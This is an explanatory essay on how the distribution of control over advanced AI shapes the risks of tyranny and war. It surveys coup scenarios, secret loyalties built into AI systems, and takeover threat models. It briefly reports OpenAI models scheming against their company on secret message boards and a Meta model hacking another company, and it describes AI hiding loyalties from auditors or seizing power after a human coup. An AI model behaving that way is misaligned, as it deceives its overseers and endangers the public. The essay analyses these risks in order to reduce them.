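# How the distribution of power over advanced AI affects the risk of oppression and armed conflict

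## Why obedient AI may still lead to tyranny or war

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Much of the research on the dangers of such systems concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. A smaller body of work assumes that the system reliably does what its controller wants. The controller is the person, company, government or group whose instructions the system follows. Even then, the controller may use the system to oppress everybody else, and controllers with comparable systems may go to war with each other.

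Having more controllers of advanced AI can reduce the risk of tyranny but increase the risk of war. A sole controller has no equal to fight, but also none to stop it from becoming a tyrant, whereas many controllers can both check and attack each other. People who agree completely about the technology may therefore disagree about whether a proposal is safe or reckless, depending on whether they fear tyranny or war.

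### Aligned with whom?

An AI system has operator alignment if it reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, whether or not their aims are good. This is a much weaker property than alignment with everyone's interests, though both are often called "alignment". *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two and argues that solving only the narrower problem, alignment with the creator, would probably still turn out badly for most people. In its scenario, a few people get early access to the most powerful models. One of them uses a model to make herself smarter, uses the added intelligence to acquire computing power, and uses that power to become smarter again, repeating the process until nobody can catch her. The best outcome the author could find was a benevolent dictatorship. A fight over resources among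 several people with early access seemed more likely, and it would favour "willingness to do whatever it takes to win" over concern for anyone else.

One reader of the essay replied that both sorts of alignment require the same technical skill, so the structures around AI projects will determine which sort is achieved. That is probably right, and it makes the problem political rather than technical. Another reader doubted that power corrupts, arguing that it lets people do what they already wanted to do and that some billionaires sincerely try to help others. Perhaps so, but then everyone's safety depends on the character of whoever wins power, and the essay's concern was that the contest would favor people with the wrong character.

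Work on making AI obedient may increase the risk of misuse while reducing the risk of misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider both risks severe. They argue that some approaches to alignment could in principle leave the risk of misuse unchanged, but that many current techniques and foreseeable improvements plausibly increase it. One likely reason is that a system that gets better at following orders also gets better at following harmful ones. Safeguards against one risk also do not protect against the other. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that human misuse may begin with a system "working exactly as intended". A model that faithfully obeys a tyrant would pass a test designed to detect hidden goals.

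Pure operator alignment is an idealisation, and some developers do not aim for it. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for its Claude models. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, it tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how such documents affect a model's training data, the examples developers use to fine-tune it and the behaviour they reward. But a developer that adds a limit to its model can presumably remove it, and the California Law Review article expresses little confidence in corporate ethics under the pressure of quarterly earnings. Such a limit makes the model less obedient to some people, but it does not settle who decides what the limit is.

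### Three levels of control

Whether control over AI is concentrated depends on which actors are being compared. Between states, the world is unipolar if one controller has far stronger AI than all others, and multipolar if several have comparable AI. In a unipolar world, the leader may or may not have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chooses.

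Within a country, companies, the government, or both may control advanced AI. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, considers futures in which the few AI companies or governments with the best systems hold most of the power to earn money and get things done. Moving control from a company to the state does not by itself spread it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that security measures for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, could give control of it to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He thinks the security risks are real and does not reject such measures, but he wants them to split authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside parties.

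The risk also depends on how many people control the organisation that gives AI its orders. The worry that one person might control it is about as old as the leading AI companies. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, recalls a 2017 memo in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two founders of OpenAI, urged Elon Musk not to adopt a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to". Until now, anyone in that position has still needed many employees. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours observes, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Their bosses must persuade them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. An AI workforce does not need to be persuaded. This is why people fear an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters.

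The levels can come apart. Consider this case:

> In *Two Palaces*, two rival states have equally capable AI. In each state, one person gives the AI its orders. The AI staffs the ministries, the police and the army, so neither ruler needs anyone else in the country to cooperate.

In Two Palaces, control over AI is divided between the states but almost completely concentrated within each one. This gives the states whatever stability a balance between equals can offer, but it does not protect either ruler's subjects from tyranny. It may even make their position worse by shielding each ruler from outside interference. In the reverse case, a single state is far ahead of all others, but its legislature, courts and agencies each hold part of the authority over its AI. Its citizens may stay free while the rest of the world is at their mercy.

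Rivalry between countries can also change who holds power within them. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. Chinese competitors are only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it consolidates all American AI development under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 its executives could seize the council outright, but they have no need to, because the AI systems that draft the proposals and assess the options already favour them. Although 80,000 Hours calls the scenario very stylised, it is plausible that fear of a foreign rival could lead a government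 to centralise AI development, and that this could give a few insiders the opportunity to take control.

### Anarchy and hierarchy

Political theorists debated this question long before AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them live in a condition of war, in which nobody can count on keeping what they make. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to hold everyone in awe. He observed that kings have no such power above them and face each other like gladiators with weapons drawn. He found this bearable because kings who stand guard in this way also protect their subjects' work.

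In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his essay *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant granted that independent neighbouring states are in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them. He still preferred this to a universal monarchy, in which one power would rule the whole world. He reasoned that laws lose their vigour as the range of government expands, and that the result is "a soulless despotism" that finally decays into anarchy. He hoped for a federation under an agreed law of nations, with no single head.

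Hobbes and Kant each saw a limit on the harm powerful rulers could do, and obedient AI threatens both limits. Hobbes could tolerate armed kings because their interests were tied to their subjects' industry. A king whose machines do the work has less reason to protect his subjects. Kant expected a world despotism to weaken with distance, as it would if it had to govern through remote officials with their own ideas. Copies of one obedient AI system might enforce the despot's laws equally well at any distance. If so, a world despotism could last much longer than Kant supposed.

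The political scientist Daniel Deudney offers a modern theory that addresses both tyranny and war, called republican security theory. "Republican" refers to a tradition of thought about how free communities restrain power, not to the American party. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AI, traces one strand of that tradition to the Greek historian Polybius, who attributed Rome's stability to its structure as well as its virtue. The consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each obstruct the others. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney (2010) argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy, in which nobody restrains your neighbour, and hierarchy, in which nobody restrains your ruler. He calls the arrangement in between, in which the parties restrain each other, negarchy.

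The second part of his theory is that changes in technology have enlarged the space within which people must avoid both extremes. States with intercontinental missiles cannot ignore each other the way villages can when their weapons cannot cross the mountains between them, so Deudney concludes that security in the nuclear age calls for a mutually restraining form of world government. Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this framework to superintelligence in a 2024 article on the control problem and "republican constitutionalism". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote their view that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God".

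If that is even roughly right, the middle ground may be hard to maintain. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn international anarchy into hierarchy. Mutually suspicious states could then come under one master without passing through any stage in which they restrain each other. The theory identifies two evils to avoid, but it does not show that there is a stable position between them once superintelligence exists.

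### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

As of October 2026, private companies build and run the most capable AI systems. Rendall and colleagues place two countries, the United States and China, at the forefront. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have comparable systems, and nobody has anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. Control is narrower inside the companies, where developers write the documents that shape how their models behave and use some models without releasing them to the public. Open-weight models spread control more widely, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. But the hardware itself comes from a small number of suppliers, and a large share of the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. Power in general is distributed unevenly, but not extremely so. According to 80,000 Hours, almost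 six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, yet no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns even one per cent.

### Four views and the facts that divide them

Some people want to divide control of AI among many companies, institutions and individuals. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues for this on the basis of rivalry with China. It holds that the United States can outcompete China at the frontier of the technology but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian system faces no domestic penalty for concentrating power. A democracy should therefore rely on plurality, which an authoritarian rival cannot copy without losing control. The essay makes an exception for capabilities that would materially help someone synthesise a pathogen, which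 it says nobody should give to an unverified stranger.

Others want one leader, or a coalition of democracies, to stay so far ahead in AI that no dictatorship can threaten them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expressed this idea in the title of a 2024 essay, *The free world must prevail*. That year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite both but oppose a race for AGI because the United States might lose it, it could start a war, and the winner might lose control of the AGI.

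A third view is that safety depends on a balance of power among rival states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilising AI projects could rupture this balance, and that the spread of capable systems would help rogue actors cause catastrophes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates their argument that if a rival races to build superintelligence, states that fear for their survival will stop it by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. A related but less confrontational proposal is for the rivals to govern the most powerful systems jointly.

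The last view is that ordinary people lose leverage in all these arrangements. 80,000 Hours explains that governments now have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, those reasons would disappear, even in a country that still held elections.

People in this debate disagree mostly about a few factual questions, beginning with whether rulers will still need other people. Every ruler so far has had a winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. If AI can replace the soldiers and officials in that coalition, it may shrink to almost nobody, and which country won the AI race would then matter much less to ordinary people. Otherwise, soldiers and officials can still check anyone who controls advanced AI by refusing to carry out orders.

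If an intelligence explosion turned a small lead in AI into one that no rival could overcome, neither a division of control nor a balance of power would last, and the case for making sure that the right party leads would be much stronger. Rendall and colleagues report reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive, including that spies might soon wipe out any advantage. A state with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, is also hard to dominate, even for an enemy with much better AI, unless that AI can locate the state's nuclear-armed submarines.

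A lead in advanced AI may be dangerous even if it would never have become decisive. Rivals who expect it to become decisive may start a preventive war, which is a war to stop another state from becoming stronger later. The leader can promise restraint, but rivals may not accept a bargain that the leader will later have the power and the motive to break. This is called a commitment problem. The case for having the democracies race ahead depends on this danger being small. If states instead try to keep a balance by threatening each other, the threats have to deter, because failed threats would lead to the attacks that everyone hoped to avoid.

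Finally, people disagree about whether rules can bind those who control AI. If laws, audits and limits built into the models can do so, a single leader might be tolerable. One obstacle is that an AI system may have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its official users. A government could divide authority over its AI among a dozen agencies without knowing that all their systems were loyal to the same person or group.

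## The case for dividing control of AI among many

People who want to divide control of AI argue that anyone seizing power still needs help from soldiers, officials and workers, whose ability to refuse protects everyone else. Advanced AI could remove that protection by making their help unnecessary.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills that matter most for seizing power, including weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No army has such robots yet. They think the risk of a coup would be significantly higher if there were only one leading AI project, but they do not assume that there will be only one.

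### Loyalty and access

An organisation that replaces its staff with AI must decide whose instructions the AI follows, and it could make the AI loyal to its head alone. Forethought describes how this might happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tensions with a rival. The head of state is commander-in-chief and insists that the robots obey him. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which comes first. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders, including one that makes a coup possible.

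It would be hard to fix this by telling the robots to obey the law. The law is often unclear, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what it requires. A robot that judged for itself whether orders were legal would sometimes refuse one that its commander sincerely believed to be legal, so armies may not want to buy it.

Secret loyalties raise a different problem, because they have to survive inspection. Davidson and his co-authors think it would currently be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but they expect this to change once AI does most AI research. An executive whose AI workforce builds the next generation of systems could have it make those systems secretly loyal to the executive, and they might later help to build weapons for the army. By the time the army inspected the weapons, it might be too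 late. The danger depends on whether methods for detecting hidden loyalties improve as fast as methods for hiding them. Davidson and his co-authors do not claim to know whether they will, but they point out that an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it is auditing.

Even an AI system with no hidden loyalty can help someone seize power if nobody else has anything as good. In April 2025, Forethought counted only three companies that had ever led on one difficult scientific test: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It expected rising costs, accelerating progress by the leader and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading projects. As of October 2026, none of these has reduced the number. Access may also narrow within a company. An executive could demand a model without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that they slow his work, and once AI did the research,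 few employees would need to use the best models.

### Three routes to power

In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, an interview about the report, Davidson uses the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how generals seize power without AI. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, and if there is a struggle they want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make everyone believe that the coup has already succeeded. They may capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. If nobody contradicts them, people start to act as though the coup has succeeded, which makes it succeed. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest do not know how many of them oppose the plotters. Mature democracies prevent this because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal to it too. A general who ordered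 them to storm the parliament would probably be arrested.

Robot soldiers could remove this protection. A head of state or senior commander could exploit the authority that the robots' designers gave him, and the head of an AI company could exploit a secret loyalty built into the robots. Somebody with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over some of the robots and disable others, which would be easier if a single AI system had designed most of them and repeated the same mistakes. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough if 10 per cent of the robots obeyed the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that robots should stay out of politics when in doubt would therefore help a plotter, because it could keep the other robots from intervening.

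These methods work only if armies have handed a good deal of force to machines, which they can decline to do. But Forethought also describes a hypothetical coup in an army that has not fully automated its forces. Most of its personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If Singh is right about how coups work, the hacked adviser would be much more useful to the plotters than a radio station.

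A private group could instead build its own force. The head of a company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI would be best placed to try, though a president could attempt a smaller version by abusing procurement rules to acquire a personal guard. At present, building an army is slow and conspicuous and takes many workers, so a government would notice and stop it. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates AI research, then replaces its employees, then automates physical work. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials.

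This is probably the least plausible route, because so much has to go right for the company. Nobody can hide an industrial base of that size, and the government would have many opportunities to inspect it, tax it or take it over. Still, the factories would look like a very successful business until they started making drones. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want governments to supervise factories according to what they could make, whatever their stated purpose.

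An elected leader is well placed to seize power because he already commands the state lawfully and can remove the checks on his power one at a time. Courts, legislatures, electoral commissions and his need for supporters all constrain him. Officials can stall, refuse orders or expose him. Davidson told AXRP that such a leader must also offer his followers a plausible ideology, because it is hard to recruit people to seize power openly. In a scenario from Forethought, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI under a new agency, and keeps the best of it for himself. With its help, his party wins elections by landslides, and he watches the population and prosecutes his opponents selectively. His AI carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which he blames on a foreign power before invoking emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can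 oppose him effectively.

The route to worry about most is a leader dismantling the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. It does not require robot soldiers, at least until near the end, and Davidson thinks mature democracies are much better protected against military coups than against this. Dividing control of AI also has its clearest benefit here. Such struggles usually go back and forth, sometimes for years, and if the courts, the legislature and the opposition had AI as good as the president's, AI would give the president much less of an advantage.

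A coup of any of these kinds might be harder to reverse than earlier ones. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because it needed the cooperation of society, much of which was unhappy with it. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace people who refused to cooperate, and later the allies who had helped him. If his country also had by far the strongest AI in the world, other countries might not be able to remove him either.

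### Wealth and public knowledge

In her profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues more broadly that a small group could come to make all the important decisions without a coup, or could use wealth and influence over public opinion to prepare one.

A company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might outgrow everybody else. Suppose a company starts with 1 per cent of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year. After fourteen years it would produce more than 99 per cent of the total, and parliaments would find it hard to make it do anything it did not want to do. The weak point in this scenario is the assumption that the company could stop everyone else from copying its technology for fourteen years. Hadshar calls the economic routes to power quite speculative, and she thinks that outgrowing the world would take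 a very concerted effort.

People would presumably object to losing power if they noticed, so Hadshar also worries about "epistemic interference", which makes it harder for them to understand what is happening and act together. If events move too fast for people to follow, they may rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them. This bias could be unintentional, because a company may never have checked whether its training produces it. Those with the best AI could also lobby every legislator individually, offering money and superhuman help with re-election. Hadshar grants that nobody knows how well this would work, and she doubts that it could concentrate power to an extreme degree by itself. It still matters for how control is divided, because having several developers protects public knowledge only if their systems give independent advice rather than sharing the same bias.

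Hadshar accepts much of the opposing case. A single AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. A single dominant country would have no equal to fight, and if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, fewer people could misuse them to make biological weapons. Power may also stay divided without special effort. Automating AI research may speed it up only slightly, in which case no developer would get far ahead, and voters, courts and the media may react in time.

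Hadshar also considers the hope that a very secure ruler would be mild. AI might create enough wealth to make everyone rich, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to silence or torture dissidents. She does not find this very persuasive, and there seems to be little reason to rely on it. Such a ruler would also have no need to be kind, and his subjects could do nothing if he stopped being mild.

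She concedes that attempts to prevent the concentration of power can backfire. Stricter government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for an official. Publicity about the danger can give people the idea of seizing power, and if everyone expects others to try, some may try first. So anyone who argues for dividing control of AI also needs to say who should get a share.

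### How widely to divide it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent developers, overseen by more than one branch of government. They would give different people access to different capabilities. According to Forethought, AI that is good at political strategy should usually go to everyone, because it is mostly beneficial and would be most dangerous if one politician had it alone. If that proved too risky, all political parties should still have it, along with employees, auditors and foreign governments. Hacking capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Military capabilities should not spread widely, but several government bodies should supervise them. Davidson and his co-authors also warn that denying a capability to everyone is risky, because if the safeguards fail, the first person to get round them has the capability alone, which is the outcome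 they most want to avoid.

Davidson and his co-authors oppose merging AI projects into one unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers. A single project would have no equally capable rival to check its systems for secret loyalties, and no competitors pushing it to release its best work. Any flaw in its systems would affect the whole government. They think even powerful people should want control divided, since none of them knows who would be in a position to seize it.

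In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, proposes to give everyone superintelligence. He rejects a single benevolent superintelligence because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favour some of them over others. He argues that safety should come from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check each other. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he would win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, a person who alone had a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, whereas people would use it to repair their own systems if everyone had one. In his view, the most dangerous thing a leading AI company could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself,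 however responsible its reasons.

Publishing a model's trained parameters, or weights, is the most complete way to give it away. A company that rents out a model can withdraw it, monitor its users or alter its behaviour, but it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer on the day of the essay. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that the model has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics processor. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its foundational model, according to *Zuckerberg* (Axios, 2026). However, users can retrain an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards, including any rule against helping with a coup.

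Zuckerberg's example of the lawyers assumes that people with the same AI have the same power. Consider this case:

In *Two Litigants*, a tenant sues her landlord, and both use the same superintelligent lawyer. The tenant can afford to run it for an hour, while the landlord can afford ten thousand copies for a month.

The tenant is better off than if only the landlord had the lawyer, but the contest is still far from fair. Meta plans to offer a free version to everyone and auction extra computing power, and the landlord would presumably outbid the tenant. Tech Policy Press objects that a few companies would still own the computing power and decide how to allocate it. Open weights do not solve this, because personal computers have far less computing power than data centres.

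Zuckerberg relies on the same inequality when he discusses crime. He expects law enforcement, the military and other defenders to keep bad actors in check because they will run the same models, or sometimes better ones, with more computing power. But a government with enough of an advantage to stop terrorists may also have enough to suppress its opponents. He could reply that a state should be stronger than any gang but weaker than its citizens as a whole. Free countries have roughly this balance now, but partly because the state needs citizens to staff it, and advanced AI could change that.

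Zuckerberg also acknowledges that a self-improving AI system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. This could defeat the whole proposal. Meta's answer is that companies committed to empowering individuals should devote enough computing power to self-improvement to stay competitive, and leave the significant majority for people's own goals. But a system 100 times as efficient as all others would need only 1 per cent of the computing power to match them. Holding a majority of the computing power therefore protects people only if the improvements quickly reach everybody else's systems. Zuckerberg thinks that competitors copy innovations within months, but also that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. If progress were fast enough, that lead might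 be enough for one developer to outweigh the rest.

He partly applies his principle to himself. He writes that no one, including him, should alone decide how superintelligence is deployed, and Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. But he also describes Meta as founder-controlled, so it is unclear how long the directors could resist him.

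Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more guarded proposal in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He thought that freedom does best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, because communities that can protect themselves do not need a strong central power and a would-be conqueror finds it hard to impose one. Buterin doubted that having many AI systems of similar strength would be enough. His experience of trying to keep any one group from dominating Ethereum made him worry that such a balance is unstable.

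Buterin's proposal seems safer than Zuckerberg's because it does not assume that defence will win whenever everyone has the same tools. That assumption is reasonable for software, which people can repair in days, but much less so for biology, where a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg proposes controlling the physical production of harmful materials, speeding up the development of cures, and changing strategy if harmful examples emerge, but the first example could be a pandemic.

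### Claude Mythos and the size of a conspiracy

Spreading AI also spreads the means of staging a coup. If a hacking model lets ten people do what once took a thousand, giving it to everyone means that many more small groups could attempt one. This worry became more concrete in spring 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could discover and exploit software weaknesses by itself and carry out multi-stage attacks. A small group with such a tool could not take over an army of human soldiers, but it might be able to cut off communications or disable a ministry during a dispute over who should govern. Other developers will probably build comparable models before long, and eventually anyone may be able to download one.

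This is a good objection to careless diffusion, but it does not show that concentrated control would be safer. If the technology has spread, the people plotters must overcome have it too. A plotter who cuts the power to a ministry still needs people to believe he has won before they will obey him, and they will be slower to believe it if a rival could soon do the same to him. Diffusion therefore seems more likely to produce disorder than a new dictator.

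Disorder may still help a leader who is already in office. The head of state in Forethought's scenario needed a cyberattack he could blame on a foreign power. If thousands of groups could carry out such attacks, he might not have to stage one, and if he did, fewer people would suspect him.

The order in which people get access therefore matters as much as how many get it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos early to selected partners, including Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools. Forethought had recommended a similar approach a year earlier. But this left a private company to decide whose infrastructure deserved protection, without agreed rules or democratic control, and a state is not wholly independent if it must ask that company for the means to defend itself.

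Zuckerberg would give the head start to the government. Under Meta's proposal, AI companies would give it copies of new models still in training, so that it could repair critical systems before the public got access. This would leave less to the companies' discretion. But unless legislators and courts got copies too, the executive branch would have the models' capabilities before those who might need to restrain it. It would be better to keep the head start for defenders but let several institutions choose which defenders get it.

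### Is misaligned AI the greater danger?

Many people who work on AI safety would say that this attention to human rulers is misplaced. Platformer, a technology newsletter, complains that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a question of how power is distributed, rather than whether people can control the systems they are building. It cites OpenAI models that schemed against the company on secret message boards. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. Giving everybody a superintelligent agent would not help if the agents did not do what their users wanted.

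Zuckerberg replies that people will not adopt agents they do not trust. If billions of people were using and scrutinising personal agents, he argues, the problem of aligning them with individuals would already have been solved, and agents with different goals would check each other. This argument is weak because people trust a system that behaves well in everyday use, and a system with hidden goals could do that too. The agents also would not check each other independently if they all ran on a handful of models and shared the same faults.

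Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply more convincingly that a coup is a danger whether or not AI is aligned. If developers learn to align AI, they may align it with one person. If they fail without realizing it, someone who believes the system is loyal may still use it to stage a coup. Forethought thinks such a coup might well succeed until the AI seized power for itself. Only obvious misalignment would make a coup less likely, because few people would entrust one to a system that visibly disobeyed them. A human coup may therefore be the first stage of an AI takeover, since a misaligned system would not have to seize control of an army if an ambitious general had already put it in charge of one.

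The reply does not show that tyranny is the greater danger, and 80,000 Hours still ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as the most pressing problem in the world. Hadshar points out that some precautions help with both, since an audit for hidden goals could uncover an AI's loyalty to a person as well as goals of its own. The two concerns conflict most over competition. Several developers can check each other, but they also have a reason to hurry and skimp on safety. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether concentrating power would increase or reduce the other dangers of AI overall. Once one group had control, it would have no one left to race, but the prospect of gaining that control could make the earlier race more reckless.

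## The case for one leader or a coalition of democracies

People who want AI to have a single leader often do so because they fear that many controllers would fight. Just one controller who would rather win than accept a balance could break the peace, and each new controller makes it more likely that someone like that is among them. This is a reason to doubt Zuckerberg's expectation that people with competing interests will keep each other in check.

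### Why many controllers might fight

One version of this argument has circulated among AI safety researchers since 2024. It assumes that developers succeed in making AI obedient, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The first advanced AI will obey whoever is in charge of it. Obedience is probably easier to achieve than concern for everyone's values, it lets developers correct their mistakes, and people who run AI projects tend to like power.
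2. The first controller will not stop others from building comparable systems. If progress is fairly slow, it would have to sabotage rival projects and then watch the whole world for new ones. That could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not have the nerve.
3. More and more people will therefore control AI that can improve itself.
4. One of them will eventually order an AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, become more intelligent and work out how to take over.
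5. Whoever attacks first will probably win.

If all of this is right, every controller has a reason to attack before somebody else does, even if everyone would prefer peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone betrays than if everyone cooperates. The controllers would play only once, because the losers would not get another turn.

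The risk that somebody attacks depends heavily on the number of controllers. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any given year. The chance of an attack within the year is then about 5 per cent with five controllers and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Each might be more cautious in a larger group, because an aggressor would have more enemies, but the risk from each would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent to keep the total at 5 per cent. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so their success so far in avoiding nuclear war offers little reassurance about a world with many more controllers. AI may spread much further than nuclear weapons have. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose an AI race, expect that better algorithms will in the long run let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

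The argument seems to require attacks to be both hard and easy. If the first controller cannot stop others from building AI, it is unclear why a later attacker could. An attacker who cannot stop them has not secured his position, because someone else can build a new system and displace him. But if an attack would succeed, the first controller could have carried it out before any rivals existed.

The best reply is that an attack might be feasible from the start but very bloody, so decent people would keep putting it off until somebody less scrupulous went ahead. This reply works, but only if attackers have a large advantage over defenders, which is plausible in biology and much less clear elsewhere. The controllers would also have superhuman advisers, who might persuade them that a fight would be a disaster for everyone.

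After discussing such objections, one proponent of the argument conceded that people might survive if a few governments controlled a handful of these systems, but not indefinitely unless AI found better ways to cooperate than humans have. The proponent hoped that the first governments to have such AI would declare a moratorium on building more, enforce it with as little violence as possible and share the benefits widely. This is a large concession, because the argument is then only against control by many parties, and a handful of allies might do as well as a single ruler.

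### One decision-maker at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton supports the case for a single authority. *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the most important features of its domain. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or even a shared moral code with effective enforcement. It could prevent wars, arms races and other harms that happen because nobody is in charge, but Bostrom acknowledged that if it goes bad, everything goes bad with it.

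In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from everyday materials. A bomb turned out to require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody could have known this before doing the physics.

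Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no authority can solve global coordination problems, and people have such varied motives that at least a few would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. If the danger came from small groups, the remedy might be extremely thorough policing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings for suspicious activity. If the danger came from states that could gain by striking first, the remedy would be effective global governance.

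Obedient AI could be a black ball if it let anyone design a plague, or if it rewarded whoever attacked first. It would also make the policing needed to prevent such attacks affordable. But the hypothesis is conditional, and Bostrom did not claim to know that it is true. It also doesn't imply that one state should have the best AI. If the danger came from small groups, several governments could each police their own territory under an agreement. This policing would protect everyone from the worst few people in the world, but it would also give the police enough power to make a tyranny permanent, so its value depends on who controls the police.

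### Why democracies want to lead

If somebody has to lead, it seems better for it to be a free country, as Aschenbrenner argued in *The free world must prevail*. He thought that states with superintelligence would dominate those without it, and that a dictator who had it might rule forever. He also thought a lead could make AI safer. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall et al.), since the United States could use up some of it on extra safety work. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

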